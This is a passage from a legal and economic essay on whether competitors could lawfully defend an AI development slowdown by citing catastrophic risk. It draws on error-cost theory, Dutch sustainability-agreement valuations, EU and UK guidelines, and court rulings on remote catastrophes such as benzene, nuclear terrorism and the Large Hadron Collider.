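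Nobody knows how a balance of harms would work in practice. Cabral (2022) estimated in *Big Tech Acquisitions* that moving to one would raise welfare by 15%, and called it "the new UK approach", but the UK never adopted it. The estimate comes from a model of start-ups, the large firms that buy them and the authority that reviews the deals. In the same model, having no merger control does about as well as using the balance of probabilities, which suggests some caution about applying the figure elsewhere.

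The CMA's fear about the burden on companies applies less to agreements between rivals, because companies that want an exemption under Article 101(3) or its British equivalent already have to prove that the benefits compensate for the harm. An expected-harm rule would change how a court weighs their evidence but would not give them a new burden.

The European Commission's draft merger guidelines only partly address whether a small chance of an enormous harm can count. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praised the draft for assessing benefits with "an equivalent degree of likelihood" to the harms they offset. That answers the complaint that benefits have to meet a higher standard than harms. But an authority can apply the same standard to both and still ignore any harm or benefit too unlikely to meet it, however large.

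### Which mistake costs more?

A court can condemn an agreement that does more good than harm, which lawyers call a false positive, or it can allow one that does more harm than good, a false negative. Let *p* be the probability that the agreement is harmful, *A* the cost of wrongly allowing it and *B* the cost of wrongly condemning it. Condemning it is the better bet when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

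*p* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

An expected-harm rule sets a cut-off probability that depends on the costs of the two mistakes. If they are equally costly, the cut-off is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. In the 30/70 merger, *A* is $1,000 million and *B* is $200 million, so the cut-off is about 17% and a 30% chance of harm is easily enough to block the merger.

The best-known argument about these costs is in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) by Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who soon afterwards became a federal judge. He argued that wrongly condemning a practice usually does more damage than wrongly allowing one. A wrongly tolerated monopoly's high prices attract competitors, who gradually wear it down, but a precedent that wrongly condemns a useful practice stops other firms from using it too, and competition can't correct the precedent. On that view *B* is larger than *A*,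 so plaintiffs should have to meet a higher standard of proof. If *B* is four times *A*, for example, the cut-off is 80%. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, by Joshua Wright and Murat Mungan, starts from Easterbrook's assumption and concludes that the standard should be stricter than the preponderance of the evidence.

Easterbrook was right that a court should consider the consequences of both wrongly condemning conduct and wrongly allowing it. His critics mostly dispute how large those consequences are. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, calls decision theory a neutral tool that conservative writers have skewed by exaggerating false positives and playing down false negatives. Gavil and Salop (2021), in *Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis*, see a similar bias, particularly in modern markets where large firms have built-in advantages.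 *Against The Sliding Scale*, a reply to them, opposes their proposals for changing the burdens of proof.

Easterbrook did not want to legalise plain cartels, but if a court is willing to examine a slowdown on its merits, his reasoning helps the companies, perhaps more than in any case he had in mind. If the court wrongly allows the slowdown, customers wait for better models until the agreement collapses or outsiders overtake its members, so the market at least partly corrects the mistake. Nothing would correct a catastrophe that followed a wrong decision to forbid the slowdown.

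The argument about precedent works against the companies, though. The harm from wrongly approving one slowdown includes the harm from cartels that would copy its defence, which was Stevens's worry about excusing the engineers. Katz and Shelanski similarly argue that it can be worth spending $10 million on a lawsuit to stop a merger that does $5 million of harm, if the lawsuit deters twenty others like it. A court could limit the damage by approving only agreements backed by strong evidence of a particular danger, which again makes the quality of the evidence decisive.

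### Very small probabilities

Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of this reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward so large that even a minute chance he is telling the truth makes it a good deal, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

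Companies could try the same argument in court. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would justify a restraint that did $50 billion of harm if extinction cost more than $50,000 trillion. That is over 400 years of the world's output, but some ways of valuing eight billion lives give a higher figure.

One answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Katz and Shelanski accept this for extremely uncertain events, because the evidence may be unreliable and companies may make claims that nobody can verify. They ask only that the authority choose its cut-off carefully and state it openly. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and the result depends on how the experts divide the danger into separate risks. With a cut-off of 0.1%, a court would ignore five separate routes to disaster that each have a probability of 0.05%, although together they amount to about 0.25%.

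It seems better to ask for evidence of the risk reduction before multiplying it by the size of the harm. Pascal's mugger keeps raising his offer without giving better evidence. A court could require the companies to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the agreement lowers the risk by at least some stated amount, and then count only that amount. This would ignore some real benefits, such as the 40% chance of a 0.2-point reduction, but the companies could not make up for a lack of evidence by describing a worse disaster.

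The plaintiffs can also invent remote possibilities. They could say that the slowdown might delay a cure for the next pandemic, or give a dictatorship a permanent lead in AI. If the court counts unsupported guesses, it has to count them from both sides.

A further problem is that a judge in a competition case hears about only one potential catastrophe. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several should not always avert every one that looks worth averting on its own, because each precaution leaves less to spend on the rest.

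### Invented numbers

The CMA's complaint that nobody can estimate these things reliably applies even more to AI risk than to digital mergers. The people with the most detailed knowledge also have a financial interest in the estimates. A judge may well suspect that a figure such as 0.2 percentage points, like Illumina's figure of ten thousand lives, is based on a guess.

Katz and Shelanski reply that the difficulty comes from the decision, not the method. An authority that declines to estimate a probability has usually treated it as zero without saying so, though the possibility remains. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a guess written as 0.2% looks more solid than the same guess in words, and a court may give it too much weight.

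The break-even formula shows which disagreements could change the result. A judge doesn't have to choose between an expert who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% if the agreement would pass on both figures or fail on both. Katz and Shelanski suggest a similar shortcut for arguments about which products belong in a market. If a merger would be harmful whether or not product D is in the market, the court doesn't need to decide whether D belongs there.

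The CMA says in *The SMS regime* that it applies the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, to its overall conclusion about a merger and need not apply it to each step of the analysis. It adds that uncertainty about how a market will develop does not by itself make harm less likely. Companies defending a slowdown could fairly ask for the same treatment, but they would still have to persuade the court of their overall conclusion.

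### Heavy tails

The expected loss can be unstable. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion, and so on, with each loss ten times as large and a tenth as likely as the one before. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss. The total depends on where the series stops, and nobody has ever observed the losses near that point. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

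Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, took this further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" assumes that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse, because people have so little experience of extreme outcomes. It also assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get closer to destitution. If that value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected benefit of protecting the future is infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly everything for a slightly smaller risk. Weitzman concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give a false sense of precision, because its answer may depend on an assumption about the very worst cases. He did not recommend that society make such a sacrifice.

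William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a very heavy tail and people are extremely averse to risk when consumption is near zero. Robert Pindyck of MIT pointed out in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the result is no longer infinite if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. He found that, with such a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one.

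The critics are right that a court does not have to deal with infinite losses. The worst that can happen to the people alive today is that they all die, and that loss is finite if their lives are given any finite value. But Weitzman's practical warning still holds, because a finite answer can depend on where the series above stops. The expected loss is $30 billion if it stops at $100 trillion and $50 billion if it stops at $10,000 trillion. An agreement that removed the whole risk at a cost of $40 billion would fail in the first case and pass in the second, and the judge would have no record of past losses to show where the series should stop.

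## What do authorities do with benefits that have no market price?

A judge who accepts that an agreement lowers a risk must still compare that benefit with what customers lose, usually in money. Clean air, animal welfare and protection from a catastrophe have no market price because nobody sells them. Competition authorities have dealt with this problem mainly when rivals agreed to pollute less or to treat animals better. In two such cases, the Dutch authority estimated the monetary value of both the benefits and the costs, and both agreements failed its assessment.

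### Five coal plants

In September 2013 Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed an Energy Agreement. Under it, electricity producers planned to close five coal-fired plants from the 1980s in 2016 and 2017. The plants had about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The producers' trade association asked the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) whether competition law allowed this. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* is an informal opinion, but it applies Article 101(3) and its Dutch equivalent much as a formal decision would.

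ACM had a research institute, ECN, model the effects. ACM then multiplied the avoided emissions of each pollutant by a shadow price, an estimate of what avoiding one kilogram is worth to society. The Netherlands had national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so each kilogram the coal plants didn't emit saved someone else the cost of cutting one. ACM used that saving as the price (the prevention-cost method). Fine particles had no ceiling, so ACM used the estimated harm to people's health and life expectancy (the damage-cost method).

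| Pollutant | Avoided per year, 2016–2021 | Price per kg | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The benefits total about €30 million a year. ECN also predicted that wholesale electricity prices would rise by 0.9%, costing Dutch users €75 million a year. Users would therefore lose €45 million a year on balance, so ACM did not need to ask whether the agreement was necessary.

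Closing the Dutch plants would also have cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 4.7 million tonnes a year, but ACM gave this reduction no value. European power producers need a tradable permit for each tonne they emit, so if the plants closed, other firms could buy the unused permits and emit the same amount elsewhere. The agreement would have passed if ACM had valued the carbon at even €10 a tonne, so the outcome depended more on whether the closures would reduce total emissions than on the price of carbon.

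AI companies would have the same difficulty if developers outside the agreement took on the customers, chips and researchers freed up by a slowdown. The companies' own restraint would not prove that the total risk from all developers had fallen.

The trade association argued that its members would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, and its consultants claimed a further saving of €18 million a year in subsidies. ACM saw no direct causal link between the closures and this saving, which was also too small to change the result. The association and its consultants also disputed the fuel prices, the shadow prices and the date when the plants would otherwise have closed. ACM replied that these uncertainties could work in either direction, but it could not resolve them in favour of the companies, which had the burden of proof.

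Critics complained that ACM had ignored most of the Energy Agreement's benefits. Henk Don, in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, replied for ACM's board that only benefits to electricity buyers could make up for their higher bills. He considered making one group pay for another's benefit a political choice, and he did not want producers to make it by selecting a public interest and charging their customers for it.

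### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In the same year, Dutch supermarkets and the poultry industry agreed to replace their regular chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21, and would get straw or grain to peck at and a longer period of unbroken darkness at night. Farmers would also reduce ammonia and dust. The changes would add €1.46 to the cost of a kilogram of breast fillet, and ACM assumed that shoppers would pay all of it.

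ACM commissioned a survey because no handbook gives a shadow price for five more days of a chicken's life. *Economische effecten van ‘Kip van Morgen’* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014) reports the answers of 1,603 households. Respondents read about how chickens live, then made 15 choices. In each, they could pick one of two imaginary kinds of chicken or buy neither. The two kinds differed in price and in six other respects, such as how long the bird had lived and whether it could go outdoors.

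Because price was one of the differences, the researchers could work out how much more the average respondent would pay for each improvement. An extra day of life was worth 2.3 cents per 500 grams of fillet, and one fewer bird per square metre was worth 11.2 cents. Five more days and two fewer birds therefore came to 34 cents, or 68 cents a kilogram. The researchers added 14 cents for cleaner air, using shadow prices as in the coal case, but nothing for the plan to use fewer antibiotics, because farmers had already gone below the target. The benefits totalled 82 cents a kilogram, a little over half the cost.

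The value of better welfare fell to 25 cents when the researchers asked people directly for the most they would pay, and rose to 92 cents when the choices did not include buying nothing. But the total benefit stayed between €0.39 and €1.06, below the cost with every method, so ACM did not have to decide which method was right. In January 2015 it announced that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption.

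The survey probably exaggerated what people would pay. Its respondents valued chicken with a one-star welfare label at €5.99 more per 500 grams than ordinary chicken. Shops charged only €1.50 more, yet the researchers classed the labelled chicken as something few people bought. They argued that any such bias would largely cancel out when they compared two kinds of chicken, which is hard to accept because the €5.99 is itself such a comparison. The agreement failed even though a bias in this direction would have helped it.

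A different bias may have weakened the case for the agreement. *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms* (Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas, 2022) reanalysed ACM's data and argued that people will pay more for humane products when most other shoppers buy them too. If so, a survey taken while nearly everyone buys the cheapest chicken could underestimate what shoppers would pay once the agreement had changed the norm.

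ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary, since supermarkets already sold some higher-welfare chicken. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?* objected that those were niche products, and that a supermarket that improved its cheapest chicken on its own might lose many customers to rivals. Later events supported ACM, which found in 2020 that virtually all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the agreement would have required. The supermarkets had made the change without the agreement, although it might have got them there sooner. Waiting to see whether competition would solve the problem was tolerable for chicken welfare, but few people would accept a five-year wait to find out whether an AI slowdown was needed.

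### The European guidelines

In 2023 the European Commission added a chapter on sustainability to its Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it judges agreements between competitors. Under that chapter, the benefits firms claim for an agreement must be objective, concrete and verifiable. Firms that claim to reduce water pollution, for example, have to explain exactly how their agreement does so and estimate the size of the reduction.

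The guidelines accept three kinds of value:

- Use value is what buyers get from the product itself, such as better taste or a longer life.
- Non-use value is what buyers will pay for the product's effect on others. The chicken survey measured this.
- Collective benefits reach people whether or not they would pay for them, as cleaner air does.

Collective benefits count only if the buyers largely overlap with, or belong to, the group that benefits, and if their own share of the benefit makes up for their loss. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit can count. Europeans who buy shirts made from cotton grown with less water and fewer chemicals usually live too far from the fields to benefit from the improvement there, so it probably doesn't qualify. The Commission particularly values reports by public authorities and recognised academic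 bodies, but admits it has little experience measuring such benefits.

An AI slowdown would pass the overlap test more easily than most environmental agreements. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, every subscriber is among the people the agreement protects. The companies would have more trouble showing that the benefit is concrete and verifiable. Under the guidelines, agreements made solely to comply with sufficiently precise, binding international treaties may also fall outside the prohibition, but no treaty requires an AI slowdown.

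Decisions since then show little about how the Commission would weigh a collective benefit. In July 2025 it gave informal approval to a plan by port operators to buy battery-powered container-handling equipment together. It thought the plan unlikely to restrict competition, so it did not need to weigh benefits against harms. In the same month it accepted guide prices for sustainable wine from growers in the Occitanie region of France, under a special rule for farming adopted in 2021. The rule exempts agreements on environmental or animal-welfare standards stricter than the law requires, if the restrictions are indispensable, whether or not consumers are compensated. The Chicken of Tomorrow might have had a better chance under this rule, though ACM's doubts about necessity would remain.

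### Britain's exception for climate change

The CMA's guidance on green agreements, also from 2023, mostly matches the Commission's. Buyers must receive enough of the benefit to make up for what they lose. But for agreements that fight climate change, the CMA counts the benefits to all consumers in the United Kingdom, including people who never buy the product. The CMA also promises not to fine firms that openly discussed their agreement with it beforehand and heard no objection.

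The CMA justified the exception by citing the exceptional scale of the threat from climate change, public concern and the UK's binding commitments to cut emissions. AI companies could make the first two arguments about catastrophic AI risk, but they can't point to a legal target for reducing it. The guidance wouldn't cover them anyway, because it is limited to environmental agreements and excludes even animal welfare.

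The CMA's approach to green agreements does not bind the courts. In the card-fee litigation, the UK Supreme Court required that the shops themselves receive a fair share of the benefits. A customer harmed by a green agreement could cite that judgment against the CMA's more generous approach.

### Benefits stated in words in American courts

American courts have no equivalent of the shadow price. As in *Microsoft*, they will consider an unquantified benefit if evidence supports it and the defendant can present it as better quality or more choice for consumers.

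*United States v. Brown University* (1993) concerned an agreement among the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to award financial aid only according to need. The universities also compared the offers they planned to make to students admitted by more than one of them. The government called this price fixing. MIT replied that the agreement left more money for poorer students, and that a more diverse student body improved the education. The trial judge ruled against MIT after considering these claims only briefly. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent the case back for a full rule-of-reason analysis, because greater access and higher quality could count as benefits to consumers. The government settled with MIT before the trial judge had to weigh those benefits.

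MIT's benefits fell within the market because they went to students choosing among colleges. In the closest American counterpart to the Dutch coal case, the benefit falls mostly outside the market. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, investment managers that own large stakes in competing coal companies. The states allege that the three agreed to press the companies to produce less coal, raising electricity prices. In the complaint, reproduced in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024), the states say that coal producers had been obeying the managers instead of the market's price signals.

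On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. S&P Global (2025) reported that the states had no direct evidence of an agreement and that Kernodle called the decision a "close call". According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, BlackRock and Vanguard joined a climate initiative on the same day and State Street followed within weeks. Parallel behaviour alone is not enough under *Twombly*, so courts look for "plus factors", further facts that make an agreement more likely than coincidence. Kernodle counted the managers' "shared moral imperative" to fight climate change as one of these factors.

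The climate motive therefore helped the states but not the managers, because "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations", as Courthouse News quotes him. The states also alleged a financial motive, since less coal meant higher coal prices.

This ruling is a warning to AI developers because the four chief executives' statements of 12 September arguably express a shared moral imperative too. If a company justifies its conduct by its sincere fear of catastrophe, the plaintiffs can use that fear as evidence that it made an agreement. But the investment managers had joined organisations with stated commitments, which goes further than praising an essay, and a Texas trial judge's ruling does not bind a court in California.

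Kernodle did not decide whether a climate benefit could ever outweigh higher prices, or whether coal output would have fallen anyway. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) stresses that the court has not yet taken up these economic questions. The managers may never ask the court to price the avoided emissions, because BlackRock denies causing any cut in output and so can hardly claim credit for the lower emissions.

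Vanguard settled in February 2026. It admitted no wrongdoing but will pay $29.5 million and keep its American businesses out of groups with climate-focused investment aims, ESG Dive reported. BlackRock and State Street are still defending the case. By April they had asked the court to decide part of it on the written pleadings alone, and the states had filed a response (Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.*). In November Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, was elected Texas attorney general, whose office leads the suit (Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He could change Texas's position, but the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists twelve other states as plaintiffs.

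A case from Michigan is closer to what the AI subscribers allege. The state accused oil companies of raising energy prices by conspiring to delay the move to cleaner energy. A court dismissed the suit in September 2026 because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused the overcharges (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*). The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* will likewise have to show that the delay they allege affected what they paid or received.

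### Which method could work for a catastrophe?

A survey like the chicken study would work badly for an AI slowdown, because it would have to tell respondents how much the slowdown lowers the risk, which is the fact in dispute. ACM did not have this problem, because the agreement stated that the chickens would live five days longer.

People's valuations also change little with the size of the benefit. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some respondents read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The three groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People who value 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds almost equally are unlikely to distinguish a risk reduction of 0.2 percentage points from one of 0.02, although the case might depend on that difference.

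Damage prices account for size much better. Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based largely on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued each prevented death at about $13 million. At that rate, cutting a person's chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points is worth $26,000 to that person.

Suppose a slowdown costs subscribers $50 billion and lowers their own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by that much. The benefit to them would exceed the cost if there were more than about 1.9 million subscribers, and the four companies almost certainly have more than that. The agreement would then pass even if the court ignored everyone else, as Don's rule requires. The rule against counting benefits to outsiders is therefore less of an obstacle to an agreement that reduces a threat to everyone's life than it was to the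 Dutch coal agreement.

If the true reduction is a hundredth of that, the benefit falls to $260 each and about 190 million subscribers are needed to cover the cost. ACM used the same kind of price list in the coal case, but it could also calculate how many kilograms of emissions to multiply the prices by, because it had a model of the electricity market and known emissions for each plant. For AI, the price per death is fairly easy to find, but the number of deaths avoided is unknown.

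A court could use the prevention-cost method to avoid putting a price on the disaster. ACM did not need to know how much harm a kilogram of sulphur dioxide does, because the government had set a ceiling on emissions and other ways to stay under it had known costs. If a legislature set a maximum acceptable risk for AI models, a court could value a slowdown by what developers would otherwise have to spend to meet that limit. But someone would still have to measure each model's risk to know whether it was under the limit.

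## How do courts outside competition law treat remote catastrophes?

Competition law has no leading case on a small chance of disaster, but courts in other areas of law have decided several. These cases concerned poisons, attacks on nuclear sites, drug-resistant bacteria and a particle collider that two plaintiffs feared would destroy the Earth. Both sides in a case about an AI slowdown could find some support in these rulings.

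### Lead in petrol

In the early 1970s most American petrol contained lead, which makes engines run better and is poisonous in high doses. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The agency had little proof that exhaust fumes had made anyone ill. People also absorb lead from food, and some children swallow old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from.

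In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Ethyl and other manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit, which later heard *Microsoft*, ruled against them by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. The expected-harm rule that economists have proposed for mergers rests on the same idea, although Wright did not multiply probability by severity.

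In 1975, an appeals court ruled on Reserve Mining, a company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of drinking water for nearby towns. Doctors had a respectable but unproved theory that swallowing the fibres causes cancer. The court found this enough to order an end to the dumping, but gave the company a reasonable time to comply because the risk was somewhat remote. Companies defending a slowdown in AI development could similarly argue that weak evidence justifies a short delay even if it would not justify a long one.

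A harm can be so unlikely that its severity does not make up for the low probability. In a footnote, Wright cited an earlier decision that let nuclear regulators say very little about the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so unlikely.

Wright's reasoning also depended on the word "endanger". Another section of the same Act covers pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which he thought did require actual harm. In 1977 Congress made the precautionary meaning explicit by changing the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". AI companies could borrow Wright's definition of danger, but the Sherman Act has no similar wording that would require a judge to act on it.

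### Benzene at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) went further than the EPA had. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no direct evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

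In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, who had written the engineers' decision two years earlier, wrote the main opinion. He said that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, and that OSHA first had to find a significant risk that the new limit would reduce. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant and act on it. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them significance begins.

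He was more definite about the standard of proof. OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presents a significant risk. It therefore had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the risk existed, but did not have to prove that any worker would probably die. The example of the two bakers relies on the same distinction. Only two other justices joined this part of the opinion, so it is persuasive rather than binding.

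If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.1% chance of it gives each subscriber a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Many expert estimates are higher, so AI developers could probably call the risk significant if the court believed those experts. But they would first have to show that the hazard exists, whereas nobody in the Benzene case doubted that benzene can cause leukaemia, and the dispute was about the dose.

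They also could not do what OSHA did and leave their critics to prove that a faster pace is safe. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at then-current levels would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. That is a risk of 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which OSHA might have defended as significant. Instead, OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective limit because it could not measure the benefits precisely. It adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time after estimating the risk.

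### Terrorists at a nuclear site

Scientists can study how a chemical affects the body at different doses, but the risk of a terrorist attack depends on what somebody decides to do. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. When the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California wanted to store spent fuel there, a local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study the effects of an attack. The NRC replied that it did not have to consider an attack because the possibility was too "remote and speculative."

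In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's argument that terrorist attacks on nuclear plants were too remote to consider in an environmental review. The court noted that the government was already spending money and effort to protect plants against such attacks. The NRC could not take the threat seriously when it planned security and then dismiss it in an environmental review. Nor did it need a numerical probability, because it could study how attackers might strike and what damage they might do without knowing how likely they were to try.

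The energy company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One question in the U.S. Department of Justice's brief, *Pacific Gas Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, was whether the NRC must consider a risk that is "not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The NRC then refused to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling outside that circuit. In its *Memorandum and Order* on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, it turned down the state's request for a similar study.

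In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the Third Circuit sided with the NRC, holding that renewing a plant's licence does not have a reasonably close causal relationship with the damage terrorists might do there. It added that the NRC had already studied the effects of an attack. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes the two rulings as a split between appeals courts. They conflict on causation, but the second ground makes the practical difference smaller, because New Jersey wanted the NRC to study something it had already examined.

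In this argument, a disaster can be "remote" because it is unlikely or because someone else's decision comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If the companies fear that a criminal will misuse an AI model, the plaintiffs could cite the Third Circuit and argue that the criminal, not the release of the model, would cause the disaster. That argument would be harder to make about a model that escapes its developer's control, because the harm wouldn't depend on an outsider's decision. Neither ruling binds a judge in an antitrust case, but the Ninth Circuit's would carry some weight in California.

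The Mothers for Peace gained little from their victory. The NRC wrote an additional assessment, which Thomas upheld in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied its 2006 rule to a Navy site in downtown San Diego and found that the Navy had properly considered the possibility of an attack. The statute requires agencies to examine a danger but lets them go ahead anyway. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more leeway in deciding which effects to study, which makes the Third Circuit's approach easier to defend.

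### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which physicists smash particles together. CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, started it up in September 2008. Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, had sued in Hawaii to stop it. They feared it would create small black holes that would swallow the planet.

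In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider because American courts had no jurisdiction over it. According to Fox News' *Doomsday Machine Lawsuit Tossed Out by Judge*, she did not address whether the collider was dangerous. The Ninth Circuit rejected plaintiff Walter Wagner's appeal in 2010. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges held that he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the collider anyway.

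A plaintiff must show a credible threat of harm to be allowed to sue over it, but a defendant can raise a danger in its defence without meeting that test. A judge could still avoid the question of AI risk by finding that the companies made no agreement or by following *Professional Engineers*.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argued that courts should not avoid ruling on remote catastrophes. He reasoned that if judges always avoid ruling, nobody outside a scientific community can challenge its decisions about safety, while always stopping experiments as a precaution would let anyone with a sufficiently complicated fear halt anything.

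He did not think cost-benefit analysis would help. Richard Posner, a well-known judge and economist of law, had tried it on an older collider on Long Island, which some people feared would turn the Earth into a small ball of "strange matter". Posner valued the research at $2.1 billion and put the building and running costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years and a loss of $500 trillion, so the expected harm was $500 million and the project lost $100 million on balance. Johnson raised the value of the research to $3 billion and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. On those figures the project gained $1.1 billion. (He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations. With it the gain is about $950 million.)

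This example is weaker evidence about catastrophes than Johnson suggests. If he had changed only the value of the research, the project would still have gained $800 million. Posner had admitted that his figure for the research was a guess, so most of the instability came from an ordinary benefit that nobody had measured. A court could have the same trouble measuring what an AI slowdown would cost subscribers.

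Johnson proposed that judges examine the scientists who give the assurances instead of trying to check the physics. Judges would consider how settled the theory is, how likely the scientists are to have made a mistake, whether their workplace discourages doubt, and what they stand to gain. Courts are used to such questions and can order people to hand over documents and testify.

CERN did not do well on the first of these tests. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider might, if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then relied on a prediction that such black holes would evaporate, until a respected theorist questioned it in 2004. By 2008 CERN was relying on a new argument based partly on observations of eight stars. Johnson thought the odds of disaster were very slight and did not conclude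 that the collider was dangerous, but because of this record he doubted claims that there was no risk.

For the chance of a mistake, he used work by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When an expert gives a probability, it is only the probability if the expert's argument is right. The full probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(disaster if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

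Suppose an expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 arguments like the expert's is wrong, and the risk is one in a thousand when the argument is wrong. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's own figure. The three philosophers noted that journals retract more than 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, and that many flawed papers are never retracted.

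The companies could use this against a plaintiffs' expert who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. But it does little to support their own figures. If their expert says 10% and the expert's argument is wrong, the true risk may be far lower. Nor does the possibility of error show that a slowdown would reduce the risk.

Johnson's strongest complaint was about bias. Every major paper used as evidence that the two colliders were safe had at least one author with ties to a laboratory that wanted to run such experiments. One paper originally described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000, under one set of assumptions, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Three of its four authors later did experiments on the Long Island machine.

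The physicists had reason to play the danger down. AI companies have the same reason when they sell their models, but they have reason to exaggerate the danger when they defend an agreement to slow down. A judge could compare what they told customers, investors and their own staff with what they say in court. An estimate that a company wrote down before it needed a defence, and that was bad for sales, would deserve more weight than one prepared for trial.

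### Precaution in the European Union

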